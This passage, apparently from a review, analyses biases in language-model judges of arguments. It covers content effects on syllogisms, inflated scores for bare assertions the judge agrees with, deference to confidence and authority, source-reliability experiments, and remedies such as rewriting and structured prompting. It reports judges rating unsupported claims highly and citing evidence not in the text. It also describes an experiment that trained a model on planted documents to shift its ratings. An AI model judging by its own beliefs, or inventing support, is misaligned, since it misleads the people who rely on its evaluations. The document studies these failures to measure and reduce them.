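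When Qwen3-14B answered directly, an unbelievable conclusion raised its criterion (c) from −0.30 to 0.81, so it accepted arguments much less readily. Its discriminability (d') also fell, from about 3.3 to 2.2, though this drop is less certain because the test set had fewer than 400 syllogisms. Step-by-step reasoning removed most of the bias in both models.

To find out where the bias comes from, Bertolazzi and colleagues looked for the direction in a model's internal activity that separates its "valid" verdicts from its "invalid" ones, and for the direction that separates "true" from "false". The similarity between the two was 0.48 to 0.64, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. For control concepts, such as harmlessness, the similarity to validity was close to zero or slightly negative. Adding the "true" direction to the model's activity while it judged validity also changed many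 of its verdicts, which is evidence of a causal link. The researchers conjecture, but did not test, that models learn the association from their training texts, where most valid arguments also have true premises.

SemEval, a series of public competitions in language processing, ran a task in 2026 on judging whether arguments are valid regardless of their content. One example argues that not all canines are fish and no fish are mammals, so every canine is a mammal. The argument is invalid, although its conclusion is true. In *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, Muhamad, Lopo and colleagues (2026) report that Google's Gemini 3 Flash judged 98.43% of the English test items correctly without any help, with a content effect of 2.13 points. They attribute two of its errors to the plausibility of the conclusions.

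Even those 2.13 points may be chance. The competition's measure ignores the direction of each difference in accuracy, so random differences cannot cancel out. Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues (2026), in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, calculated the content effect that a completely unbiased model would show on average:

expected content effect ≈ 200 × √(*a*(1 − *a*) / (π*N*)),

where *a* is the model's accuracy and *N* is the number of items in each of the four groups. The English test had 191 items, or about 48 per group, so an unbiased model with Gemini's accuracy would be expected to show an effect of about 2.0. By this standard only four entries in the English validity task had a significant content effect. Most entrants had built their systems to suppress it, however, so the results say little about unaided models in general. The smaller Qwen3-4B, without such help, scored 84% with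 an effect of 14.7 on a larger validation set, far more than the formula allows for chance. Some of that may be a general lean towards one verdict, which the measure also counts.

### Bare assertions and well-made counterarguments

A model can settle whether a syllogism is valid by following a procedure that ignores its content, but everyday arguments have no such procedure. In *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026) had fifteen models rate the persuasiveness of everyday arguments from 1 to 7. The arguments came from ConvinceQA, a collection of 27,756 arguments for and against 1,263 claims. The claims include matters of opinion, misinformation and harmful claims such as stereotypes about social groups.

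The simplest arguments in the collection are single sentences with no support. One model gave "Drinking bleach can cure COVID-19" a 1 and "Drinking bleach cannot cure COVID-19" a 6, and praised the second for "its reliance on evidence and scientific consensus", though it contains no evidence. Human raters gave both versions a 1. For harmful claims, every model scored the negated version higher than the original on average, by 0.78 points for Qwen3-4B and 2.56 for Aya-Expanse-8B. Most of the models are small, but the much larger DeepSeek v3.2 had a gap of 2.51. A bare assertion that a model agreed with could score 6 or 7 while a well-made argument for the other side scored 1 or 2.

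None of the four prompts tested removed the gap, including one that told the judge to assess the rhetoric whether or not it agreed with the argument. Zahraei and colleagues report that explicit instructions of this kind made the bias worse in 35% to 43% of conditions. An instruction with no effect would make it worse about half the time by chance, so these figures suggest that the instructions mostly did nothing or helped a little.

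The researchers then examined the reasons that eight models gave when they rated a bare assertion 5 or higher, and found three failure modes. In 1% of these high ratings, the judge cited specific evidence that was not in the text. For example, it credited the sentence "Vaccines do not cause autism" with studies by the National Academy of Sciences. In 11% of them, it appealed vaguely to experts or a scientific consensus. In the other 88%, it wrote that the argument lacked support but still gave a high score, usually on the grounds that the claim was true. The researchers call this third mode belief-conditioned rating inflation.

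Training appears to strengthen the effect. For Tulu-3, an open model with published versions from each stage of its training, the gap on misinformation was 2.44 points after training on example answers. It rose to 3.29 after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers and changed little in the final stage. Zahraei and colleagues blame the data rather than the training method, but the stages differ in both.

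A bare assertion gives a judge little to assess except the claim itself, so the researchers also tested essays and debates, using 100 false claims and 100 harmful stereotypes. The essays had the same structure but opposite conclusions. In the debates, two speakers argued opposite sides in speeches with the same structure, and the researchers swapped the speakers' positions to control for order. For harmful claims, the table shows the advantage in points for the side the models agreed with.

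| Model | Bare assertions | Essays | Debates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.86 | 3.40 | 2.22 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.57 | 2.76 | 2.05 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 1.83 | 0.76 | 0.36 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.68 | 0.24 | 0.62 |

The four models differ little on bare assertions, but on essays Gemma's gap is fourteen times as large as Llama's. Some judges apparently rate the truth of the claim only when a text offers nothing else to rate, while others do so even when given a full argument. Results for bare assertions therefore don't predict how a judge will rate real essays.

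Asking for explicit reasoning increased the bias in 40% of conditions. In one of them, OLMo's gap in the debates rose from 0.36 to 2.86. Reasoning had reduced the bias on syllogisms, probably because the models used it to work through the logical form. Judging persuasiveness involves no such form, and the judges often considered whether the claim was accurate in their written reasoning.

A third check gave models a document that supported a claim they rejected. Gemma and two other small models sided with their own view in 84% to 90% of the cases about misinformation, while GPT-4o-mini did so in 39% and OLMo in 19%. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem when models graded answers to factual questions. Their scores became unreliable when the supplied reference answer conflicted with what they had learned in training.

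People also rate arguments higher when they agree with them. In *For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality*, participants stated their views on eight political claims and then rated an argument for each claim. They rated good arguments above bad ones, but their agreement with the claim affected the ratings more. According to PsyPost's *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions*, the effect of agreement in the first experiment was about three times that of argument quality. This ratio depends on how bad the bad arguments were, so it would not apply to other texts. Because agreement affects human ratings, a model judge can match them closely by sharing the raters' opinions.

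*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that models were more persuasive when they defended positions they agreed with, but that their arguments against their own views got higher quality ratings in pairwise comparisons. Those higher ratings are only indirect evidence against a judge favoring arguments it agrees with, because the views belonged to the debaters and not to the judge.

### Is it wrong to mark down an argument for a false conclusion?

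A defender of the judges could reply that a false conclusion is a good reason to suspect the argument. The premises of a valid argument can together be no more probable than its conclusion. A similar limit holds for everyday arguments. Let *s* be how probable the conclusion would be if the premises were true. Then

P(premises) ≤ P(conclusion) / *s*.

Suppose a judge gives a conclusion a 5% chance of being true and reads an argument whose premises, if true, would make that conclusion 80% probable. The premises have at most a 6.25% chance of all being true (0.05/0.8), so the judge can be fairly sure that at least one is false without knowing which.

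This justifies a low mark for soundness or, in an everyday argument, for the acceptability of the premises. It doesn't justify a low mark for validity, which depends only on form, or for sufficiency, which concerns *s*. If a judge lowers all of these marks together, someone who asks whether a report's evidence supports a surprising conclusion may get a rating that reflects only how surprising the conclusion is.

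The reply also doesn't justify high marks for bare assertions. "Drinking bleach cannot cure COVID-19" contains no premises or inferences, so its truth is not evidence of good reasoning. Its truth might be relevant to persuasiveness, because most audiences would accept the sentence, but they would have accepted it before reading it. A prompt to assess only the rhetoric also excludes the sentence's truth from the assessment.

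To address this reply, Zahraei and colleagues invented a person, Dr Soriel Anvik, about whom there are no facts. They trained one copy of OLMo-3-7B on 1,002 documents praising him and another on 836 documents criticizing him. After training on the praise, the rating of "Soriel Anvik is smart" rose from 1 to 6, and the rating of a strong argument against him fell from 7 to 1. After training on the criticism, the rating of "Soriel Anvik is not smart" rose from 1 to 7. These are the extreme cases, and the reported average shifts were between 1.0 and 1.7 points.

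The experiment is good evidence that training a model to accept a claim changes its ratings of arguments about that claim. It also rules out a simple preference for sentences containing "not", since affirmative sentences were rated higher after training on praise. It does not show that using belief is unreasonable, because a person who read a thousand admiring documents would also have grounds to think that Anvik was smart and to doubt an argument that he was not. The ratings are wrong because the sentences contain no argument, whatever the reader believes about him. In practice, whoever chooses a judge's training documents can influence which side it favours.

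### How agreement can look like a style effect

Agreement can mislead an experiment on style even when it uses minimal pairs. Confident wording often makes a writer's position more obvious, and a judge that favours the position may then reward it more. Suppose that a judge already believes that the new bus raised sales. The researchers write equally good arguments for and against that conclusion, in plain and in polished wording, and get these invented averages on a 10-point scale:

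| | Plain | Polished | Apparent style effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bus raised sales | 6.2 | 7.0 | +0.8 |
| The bus did not raise sales | 4.8 | 4.2 | −0.6 |

Researchers who saw only the first row would conclude that polish adds 0.8 points, while those who saw only the second would conclude that it lowers the score. Averaged over both rows, polish adds only 0.1 points, but it doubles the favoured side's advantage, from 1.4 points to 2.8. Testing only one side can therefore mislead. Wan and colleagues, for example, edited only the web paragraphs that argued for "yes", so their results for references and confidence might have differed on the "no" side.

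The problem is worse when the texts are not minimal pairs. If the polished essays in a collection mostly defend popular views, a judge that rewards those views will seem to reward polish. Durmus and Cardie (2018), in *Exploring the Role of Prior Beliefs for Argument Persuasion*, raised the same objection to studies of human readers, since a debater may win because of the readers' prior beliefs rather than the language used. They took the readers' political and religious views into account.

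A stance-swapped control puts every style on both sides of every issue. The two sides need equally strong reasoning, so inserting "not" isn't enough. The counterpart of the plain bus argument might be "Shop sales rose no faster on streets with the new bus than on comparable streets without it, so the bus probably did not raise sales." For a claim like the one about bleach, experimenters would have to invent strong evidence for the false side, and a judge may reasonably doubt it. They can avoid this by choosing questions that are still open, or by telling the judge to assume that the premises are true and rate only how well they support the conclusion. They should also ask the judge beforehand whether it agrees with each claim, because they may guess wrongly which side it favours.

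The other option is to keep the texts the same and change the judge's belief, as the training on the invented Dr Anvik did. Two copies of a model with opposite beliefs then rate the same texts, so differences in writing or evidence can't explain a difference in their ratings. If both copies rate the polished version higher by the same amount, their opposite beliefs can't be the reason.

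## Is it an error to give weight to confidence and authority?

A judge that believes a claim more because an expert endorses it may be reasoning well. Patients accept diagnoses they cannot check, and they are usually right to. So the measured effects of confidence and authority on model judges are not all mistakes. Whether a judge should respond to these cues depends on how often they accompany true claims and on what the judge has to assess.

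### Arguments from expert opinion

Traditional lists of fallacies include the appeal to authority, or *argumentum ad verecundiam*. It usually takes the form that a claim is true because an expert on the subject says so. LibreTexts' *Evaluating Claims to Expertise*, a chapter of an open textbook, points out that such arguments aren't valid, because even the best experts can be wrong. But both versions of the bus argument also fail that test. The chapter adds that appeals to authority can still give strong support, especially when the authorities are good and agree.

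Walton, in *Media Argumentation*, treats appeals to expert opinion as reasonable but open to being overturned by new evidence, and gives six critical questions for testing them. The table shows these questions applied to an economist's claim that the new bus raised shop sales.

| Critical question | In the bus example |
|---|---|
| Expertise | How good an economist is this? |
| Field | Does the economist know about retail and transport, or only about interest rates? |
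| Opinion | Did the economist say that the bus raised sales, or that it might have? |
| Trustworthiness | Is the economist honest, and does the bus company pay for the advice? |
| Consistency | Do other economists agree? |
| Backup evidence | Has the economist seen the sales figures? |

If someone raises one of these questions, the argument loses its force until the question is answered. That works well in a conversation, where the other side can reply, but a model judge usually has only the text. *Expert Authority and Ad Verecundiam Arguments* (2010) notes, in discussing Walton's account, that applying the questions requires knowing who is an expert in which area. A sentence such as "an economist agrees" contains almost none of that information. The questions also don't settle how much weight an endorsement deserves when some answers are good and others are doubtful.

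### How much an endorsement is worth

Probability theory can quantify how much weight to give confidence and authority. Hahn and Oaksford (2006), in *A Bayesian approach to informal argument fallacies*, examined arguments from ignorance, circular arguments and slippery slopes. They found that each has the same structure as arguments that people widely accept, so form alone can't explain why the bad examples are bad. Hahn and Oaksford (2007), in *The rationality of informal argumentation*, developed this into a theory in which an argument's strength depends on its content and comes in degrees. Hahn, Harris and Corner, in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, then argued that the theory can also capture the reliability of the person making the argument, which traditional approaches don't address.

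The calculation uses Bayes' rule, which gives the odds that a claim is true after a speaker has asserted it:

odds after = odds before × P(speaker asserts it | true) / P(speaker asserts it | false).

Suppose the claim about the bus is as likely to be true as false, so the odds are 1 to 1. The economist would assert it with probability 0.8 if it were true and 0.2 if false. The ratio of these probabilities is 4, so the odds become 4 to 1 and belief rises from 50% to 80%. A lobbyist who would assert the claim equally often whether or not it was true has a ratio of 1, so the lobbyist's word leaves belief at 50%, however impressive their title.

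The same endorsement has less effect on an improbable claim. If the judge initially gives the claim a 5% chance of being true, the economist's endorsement raises that only to about 17%. A judge can therefore respect experts and still doubt a conclusion that one of them supports, which is one legitimate use of prior belief.

Harris, Hahn and colleagues (2015), in *The Appeal to Expert Opinion*, turned Walton's scheme into a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities that includes the expert's expertise and trustworthiness. To see how trustworthiness affects the result in a simplified case, suppose there is an even chance that the bus company pays the economist, and that a paid economist would make the claim whether or not it is true. The economist would then make the claim with probability 0.9 if it is true (the average of 0.8 and 1) and 0.6 if it is false (the average of 0.2 and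 1). The ratio of these probabilities falls from 4 to 1.5, so belief rises only to 60%.

Consistency between experts, by contrast, can strengthen the evidence. If a second, unpaid economist independently reaches the same view as the first, the likelihood ratios multiply to 16 and belief rises to 94%. If the second economist is only repeating the first, belief should not change.

In two experiments, Harris and colleagues had people rate how convincing a claim was after an expert had supported it. The ratings broadly matched the network's predictions, so people's deference to experts follows at least roughly the pattern that Bayes' rule recommends.

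Language models also discount second-hand information. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, gave models a new fact that should raise or lower their estimate of a claim's probability, introduced either as "Here is something else you learned" or as "Someone said that". The second wording reduced the movement in the right direction by 2.0 to 8.9 percentage points in 13 of 15 model configurations. In some configurations, it also made the estimate move the wrong way more often. A simple discount looks sensible, but it would not have that effect. The study specified the correct direction of each change but not its correct size, so the results don't show whether the models discounted too much or too little.

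### Confidence as evidence

Confident wording such as "certainly" is also evidence for a claim if the speaker uses it more often about true claims than about false ones. People seem to assume that speakers do, and psychologists call this assumption the confidence heuristic.

In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, Price and Stone (2004) had students evaluate two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chance that various stocks would rise. One was reasonably well calibrated, meaning that stocks given a 70% chance rose about 70% of the time. The other was overconfident and gave more extreme estimates. In all three experiments the students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser, and in two of them the advisers' confidence affected how knowledgeable they seemed.

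People stop relying on confidence when they learn that it has misled them. In an experiment in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney et al., 2007), students at first found the confident one of two witnesses to a car accident more credible. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about something else that day, one confidently and one not, they found the unconfident witness more credible.

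A Bayesian listener would show the same reversal. Suppose the listener doesn't know whether a speaker is careful or careless, and half of either speaker's claims are true. A careful speaker attaches "certainly" to 60% of true claims and 10% of false ones, and hedges the rest. A careless speaker attaches it to 90% of both.

| What the listener has seen | Chance that the speaker is careful | Belief in the next claim made with "certainly" |
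|---|---|---|
| No earlier claims | 50% | 60% |
| One false claim made with "certainly" | 10% | 51% |
| One false claim made with a hedge | 90% | 78% |

A speaker who makes a confident mistake is probably careless, so their "certainly" then means almost nothing, while one who hedges a mistake is probably careful, so their "certainly" means more than before. A real listener would also take any mistake as a sign that the speaker knows less, which would lower the last two figures. In later experiments with opposing witnesses, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney found that neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained whom people believed. They concluded that people assume confidence is informative until they get evidence about a speaker's calibration, and then rely on that evidence instead.

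Getting that evidence requires feedback on who was right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that such feedback was crucial for people to adjust to the reliability of a language model's advice. It also describes Pescetelli and Yeung (2021), in which people without feedback put more trust in advisers who confidently agreed with them. That method is reasonable only for people whose own opinions are mostly correct. Most model judges also receive no such feedback.

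### When the cue should count for little

An authority's agreement is evidence that a claim is true, but not that it follows from other claims. Suppose we add "A respected economist agrees" to the version of the bus argument without the comparison streets. A judge may count this as another premise, and it may make the conclusion more probable. But the sales figures support the conclusion no better than before, so the economist's agreement is irrelevant if the judge has to assess only how well those figures support the conclusion.

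Confident wording deserves even less weight, because it isn't a premise. It might suggest that the writer has checked the sales figures, which is relevant to whether they are acceptable. But it doesn't affect whether the argument is valid or whether its premises sufficiently support the conclusion.

An expert can also vouch for the reasoning itself. A statistician's word that a proof is valid doesn't make it valid, but it gives someone who can't follow the proof a good reason to believe that it is. It should matter much less to someone who can check the proof themselves. A judge that has checked every step and found an error may put the chance that the proof is valid at 1%. If an expert is four times as likely to endorse a valid proof as an invalid one, the expert's endorsement should raise that chance only to about 4%.

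In the experiment by Brown and colleagues, the judge that found all 200 customer records had already settled the question, so it was wrong to defer to the expert's note. Other cases are less clear. Without a note, Claude Opus 4.7 was right in about three-quarters of its verdicts. If its errors were unrelated to the expert's, deferring to any expert who was right more often than that would have made it more accurate, but the note didn't include the expert's accuracy.

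Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, measured this trade-off in nine models. The more competent a model was on a question, the more reliable a source had to be to improve its answer, so the same source could help on hard questions and hurt on easy ones. No policy based only on the source was best for any of the models. But ignoring sources was worse than trusting them. When a source was right 80% of the time and otherwise gave a near miss, always consulting it lowered a model's accuracy by up to 9.5 percentage points compared with the ideal policy, while never consulting it lowered accuracy by 18 to 35 points.

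A judge that can check a claim may not do so. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), six models reliably spotted fabricated statistics when they examined a source on its own, but treated the same statistics as valid when they had to combine several sources. Some endorsed the source even after noting the fabrication in their reasoning. Models can also give too much weight to contradiction. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (2025) compared a model's confidence after advice with that of an ideal Bayesian observer. The model gave too much weight to advice against its first answer, but did not significantly overweight advice that agreed with it.

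A cue also loses its value if anyone can produce it at no cost. In the bus example, the economist's endorsement was worth a ratio of 4 because only 20% of false claims would receive it. If writers learn that judges reward endorsements and start to invent them, that share goes up:

| Share of true claims with an endorsement | Share of false claims with an endorsement | Belief in an endorsed claim |
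|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 80% |
| 80% | 40% | 67% |
| 80% | 60% | 57% |
| 80% | 80% | 50% |

A judge that learned its trust from the first row would be badly wrong in the last.

This can happen without anyone lying. Wixted and Wells (2017) describe an investigating officer who tells a hesitant eyewitness that they have picked the right suspect. The remark makes the witness more confident without adding any evidence, and at trial the jury hears an honest, confident but mistaken identification.

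Reputation gives people a reason not to overstate their confidence, since a speaker who is confidently wrong loses credibility, as the car accident experiment showed. *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (2026) argues that text from a language model lacks this backing, because it has no reputation at stake and no traceable chain of testimony behind it, and its manner is a product of training. That may go too far if it means that a model's confidence is uninformative. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) found a strong, though biased, association between models' reported confidence and their accuracy. But anyone can instruct a model to rewrite a text in a confident tone, and the tone then carries no information about whether the text is correct.

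A hedge can remain informative even when "certainly" no longer is, because a writer who only wants to win has no reason to add "I'm not sure". This partly defends the model judges in earlier experiments, which penalized hedges much more than they rewarded strengtheners. It doesn't excuse the judges of EMBER's factual answers, because a reference answer was available.

### A test that separates rational use from bias

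An experimenter can test whether a judge responds rationally to confidence by varying how reliably confidence indicates truth. A single measurement of the judge's response isn't enough. The judge might see twenty earlier claims by a writer, ten confident and ten hedged, and be told which were true. It then estimates how likely a new claim by the same writer is to be true, and the experimenter compares its estimates for confident and hedged versions of the claim.

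| Confident claims that were true | Hedged claims that were true | Rational effect of confidence on belief |
|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 | about +40 points |
| 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0 |
| 5 of 10 | 9 of 10 | about −40 points |

A rational judge's response should change sign from the first row to the last, and its size should be a little under 40 points because ten claims are a small sample. A judge with a fixed bias would add about the same amount in every row. Real judges may do some of both. The average over the three rows then measures the bias, and the change between rows measures how well the judge uses the record. If the question were whether a conclusion follows from premises that the judge can read, the right response would be zero in every row.

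No one seems to have published a version of this test on models that uses confident wording. Several experiments from 2026 vary the reliability of a source instead, and models differ greatly in whether they take that reliability into account.

*Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (Guan, 2026) showed six models the records of two fictional villagers who forecast river levels. One had been right in 18 of 20 weeks and the other in 10. If the river is equally likely to rise or fall, a new forecast deserves about 40 points more credence on a 100-point scale when it comes from the better forecaster. The increase in the models' credence ranged from 15.5 points (Llama 3.3 70B) to 41.1 points (Qwen3.5-27B), so some came close to the rational response.

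Five of the models also trusted the better forecaster 18 to 30 points more on hidden natural causes, such as whether a fever came from the goat pens, but almost no more on claims about spirits. This is a version of Walton's field question, although the models also gave claims about spirits so little credence at the start that an endorsement from the weaker forecaster could hardly lower it. In four of the five models, the gap remained when a different prompt raised that initial credence.

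When two sources conflict, many models ignore the sources' track records. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) gave 13 models conflicting reports from two sources, one with a better record than the other. They then swapped the records and measured how much the share of choices for one report changed. If the reports are otherwise equal, a judge that goes by the record should switch every time, changing that share by 100 percentage points.

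| Model | Identified the source with the better record | Change in choices when the records were exchanged (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100.0% | 100.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100.0% | 88.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100.0% | 73.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 6.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 |

All six models identified the better source when a separate prompt asked them to. GPT-5.4 hardly used this information, but it responded strongly (70.2 points) to whether the reports rested on independent evidence, which is also a good reason to believe a report. Qwen3.5-27B's choices are harder to justify, because exchanging the records changed them by 0.7 points, while changing the order of the reports in the text changed them by 43.7.

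In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, Ravikiran and Vohra (2026) told models how accurate the source was. Four models answered multiple-choice questions, then saw the same questions with a note that "a source that is correct N% of the time" had chosen a particular wrong option. The table shows how often a model switched from a right answer to that option.

| Model | Source right 20% of the time | 50% | 90% |
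|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% |

Gemma looks worst in the last column, but it followed sources more often when their stated accuracy was higher. Ravikiran and Vohra warn that the figures don't prove excessive deference, since a source that is right 90% of the time is real evidence. Qwen3-32B shows the clearest bias, because it gave up about a quarter of its right answers however poor the source was. GPT-5.4 was steady because it gave every source little weight. It had answered only 46% of the questions correctly without help, so it would probably have benefited from following the best source more often.

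Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, compared two small models directly with Bayes' rule. On a question with four options, a source with accuracy *r* names a given option with probability *r* if it is right and (1 − *r*)/3 if it is wrong. Its suggestion should therefore raise the logarithm of the odds for that option by

log(3*r* / (1 − *r*)).

The ideal shift in log-odds is zero at *r* = 25%, where the source is guessing, and negative below that. Raising the stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should increase the shift by 5.89. It increased by 1.46 in Qwen 3.5 2B (25% of the ideal amount) and by 0.40 in Gemma 4 E2B (7%). Both models moved *towards* the suggested answer even when they were told that the source was never right. A suggestion from "my dog" produced an average shift of at least 2, enough to raise an answer's probability from 50% to 88%. Larger models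 may do better, and results from the four that Ravikiran and Vohra tested suggest that at least some do.

In all these experiments, the prompt supplied the source's record or accuracy. In ordinary use, a judge has to rely on what it learned about sources in training. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze et al., 2026) tested this by attributing claims to real news sites with independent reliability scores. Across 13 models and 670,000 trials, the models changed their answers more for popular sites than for reliable ones, though both effects were small.

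## Can rewriting, prompting or training make a judge less sensitive to style?

A remedy for a judge's sensitivity to style can change the text before the judge reads it, the judge's instructions, its scores afterwards, or the model itself. Any of these can seem to work just by making the judge stricter, since a judge that rejects every argument also rejects every polished bad one. A fair test must therefore also count the good arguments that the remedy causes the judge to reject. The remedy should improve discriminability (d'). If it only raises the criterion (c), the user could get much the same result more easily by requiring a higher score for acceptance.

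### Rewriting the text first

Style neutralization means rewriting every argument in one plain register before the judge sees it. The polished bus argument without the comparison streets reads: "Let there be no doubt about what happened. Where the new bus runs, shop sales rose. The lesson is plain: the bus probably raised sales." A careful rewriter could proceed as follows:

1. Delete anything that asserts nothing about the bus or the shops. The first sentence goes.
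2. Replace ornamental links with ordinary ones, so that "The lesson is plain" becomes "so".
3. Keep every word that limits a claim, in this case "probably".
4. State the premises first and the conclusion last, in standard phrasing.

The result is "Shop sales rose on streets with the new bus, so the bus probably raised sales." This matches the plain version word for word, so the judge has no difference in style to respond to.

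The rewriter can also go wrong by adding evidence the original argument lacked. It might write "Shop sales rose on streets with the new bus but not on comparable streets, so the bus probably raised sales." A competent author would probably have made that comparison, and a language model tends to write what a competent author would. A judge would be right to raise the argument's score from 1 to 2, but the improvement came from the rewriter. Nobody would notice the addition without comparing the two texts.

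Or the rewriter might treat "probably" as filler and write "so the bus raised sales". The same evidence then has to support a stronger claim, and a fair judge will mark the argument down. Deleting a hedge from a premise instead makes the argument look better than it is, because "sales rose" is stronger evidence than "sales may have risen".

Even a perfect rewriter doesn't always help the judge. In the earlier worked case, with 100 good and 100 bad arguments, the effect of neutralization on d' depends on who had been using the polish:

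| Wording the judge sees | Good accepted | Bad accepted | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the bad arguments polished | 80 | 45 | 0.97 |
| Only the good arguments polished | 90 | 30 | 1.81 |
| All neutralized | 80 | 30 | 1.37 |

Neutralizing style helps a judge tell strong arguments from weak ones when the weak ones are better written. When the strong ones are better written, it removes a cue that happened to help the judge. If strong and weak arguments are equally likely to be polished, neutralizing style improves accuracy little overall, although it may lead to fairer treatment of individual writers.

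Neutralization helps less when the rewriter silently repairs bad arguments. In the pairwise version of the worked case, the judge chose a good plain argument over a bad polished one 75% of the time, and neutralization would raise that to 83%. But if a repaired argument is as good as its rival, the judge will pick the original good argument only half the time. The gain disappears once the rewriter repairs about 24% of the bad arguments.

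Some evidence suggests that a neutralizing rewriter could remove most of the persuasive effect of padding by deleting it, without changing the argument. In *Reasoning or Rambling?*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) had one model try to talk another into changing its answer to a question. The persuader succeeded 46.3% of the time when the message left out its reasoning trace, 65.8% when the message included the trace, and 62.3% when meaningless padding of the same length replaced the trace. Twenty tokens (word fragments) of padding had hardly any effect, but a thousand raised the rate to 67.8%. Content mattered too, since replacing the trace with a different model's reasoning about the same question lowered the rate to 32.4%.

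By contrast, in JUPE, the benchmark of questions about images, persuasive explanations misled judges no more than the reasoning traces they were rewritten from, so removing the rhetoric would not have helped. Neutralization leaves a plausible case for a wrong answer intact, because the rewriter is supposed to change only the style.

### Setting out the structure first

Structure-first prompting leaves the text alone and makes the judge do its work in a fixed order. For the same polished bus argument, a good judge would write something like this:

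1. Premise: shop sales rose on the streets where the new bus runs.
2. Conclusion: the bus probably raised sales.
3. Missing link: sales on those streets would not have risen as much without the bus.
4. Critical questions: Did sales also rise on comparable streets? Did anything else change on the bus streets? Did the rise begin after the bus started running?
5. Rating: the text answers none of these questions, so it gets 1 out of 3 for sufficiency.

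The list excludes the confident opening because it is neither a premise nor a conclusion. The version with the comparison streets answers the first question and could score a 2.

In step 3, the judge might write out the missing link and then treat it as something the author had supported, the same risk as when a rewriter silently repairs an argument. Step 4 could make the judge too harsh. No everyday argument answers every critical question, so a judge that looks for unanswered ones can find a reason to fail any argument. The prompt should ask how much support the answered questions provide, and testing should include some good arguments to check that the judge still passes them.

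The closest published experiment concerns naming fallacies. In *Large Language Models Are Better Logical Fallacy Reasoners*, Jeong, Jang and Park (2025) had a model write a counterargument to each text, explain the text's reasoning and state the text's goal. The model then turned each of these into a question about the text. A classifier tried to name the fallacy using each question separately, and the researchers recorded its confidence each time. They then put all three questions in a final prompt, ranked by confidence.

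The table shows GPT-4's average F1 across the labels in five collections.

| Collection | Plain prompt | With the three ranked questions |
|---|---|---|
| News propaganda | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| General dialogues | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Educational examples | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Covid-19 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| Climate news | 0.11 | 0.71 |

The gains on three of the collections are very large, though the Covid-19 result is weak evidence. Every accuracy reported for that collection is a multiple of one-fourteenth, so the test set probably had only about 14 texts.

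Questions based on explanations worked best overall, followed by those based on goals and then those based on counterarguments. It is as easy to write a counterargument to a good argument as to a bad one, and the counterargument may attack the conclusion without showing what is wrong with the inference. Explaining an argument requires stating how the premises are supposed to lead to the conclusion, as does structure-first prompting.

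Jeong and colleagues didn't vary the wording, so their experiment doesn't show that such questions make a judge less sensitive to style. It also doesn't show whether d' improved. Four of the five collections include texts without a fallacy, but the overall scores don't show how many of those the models labelled as fallacious. Naming a fallacy is also only partly a matter of logic. One of the paper's examples of a faulty generalization is "Annie must like Starbucks because all girls like Starbucks". If Annie is a girl, this argument is valid, and its fault is a false premise.

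### Warnings and solving the problem first

A warning is the easiest remedy to apply, because it adds only a sentence to the prompt. Cai and colleagues tested five such sentences on ten JUPE judges that had received persuasive explanations. The table shows the average rejection rates, with d' and c calculated from those averages.

| Added instruction | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | d' | c |
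|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.4% | 11.3% | 0.52 | −0.95 |
| Be conservative in accepting the answer | 30.4% | 14.3% | 0.55 | −0.79 |
| Work out your own answer first | 27.5% | 13.3% | 0.51 | −0.86 |
| The explanation may bias you | 25.3% | 11.7% | 0.53 | −0.93 |
| The explanation may be persuasive | 25.2% | 11.2% | 0.55 | −0.94 |
| Summarize the explanation first | 24.2% | 11.8% | 0.49 | −0.94 |
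| *No explanation shown* | 40.2% | 22.5% | 0.51 | −0.50 |

None of the instructions clearly changed d', which stayed close to 0.5. The instruction to be conservative raised the judges' threshold for accepting an answer by about a third as much as the explanations had lowered it. With that instruction, the judges rejected six more of every 100 wrong answers and three more of every 100 right ones. This raises overall accuracy when more than a third of the answers are wrong.

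When judges saw the same explanations, adding the conservative instruction lowered their acceptance of right answers from 88.7% to 85.7%. The paper reports an 11% increase because it compares judges that saw an explanation and the instruction with judges that saw no explanation.

Individual judges responded very differently. The conservative instruction nearly doubled the share of wrong answers that Gemma 3-12B rejected, from 25.8% to 48.5%, but it also raised the share of right answers rejected from 9.8% to 24.8%, so its d' stayed at 0.64. InternVL3.5-8B became slightly less likely to reject wrong answers. The strongest evidence for solving the problem first comes from Gemini 3 Flash, which rejected 37.4% of wrong answers instead of 30.8%, while its rejection of right answers hardly changed (5.2% and 5.4%). That looks like better discrimination, but it is one judge out of ten and could be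 chance.

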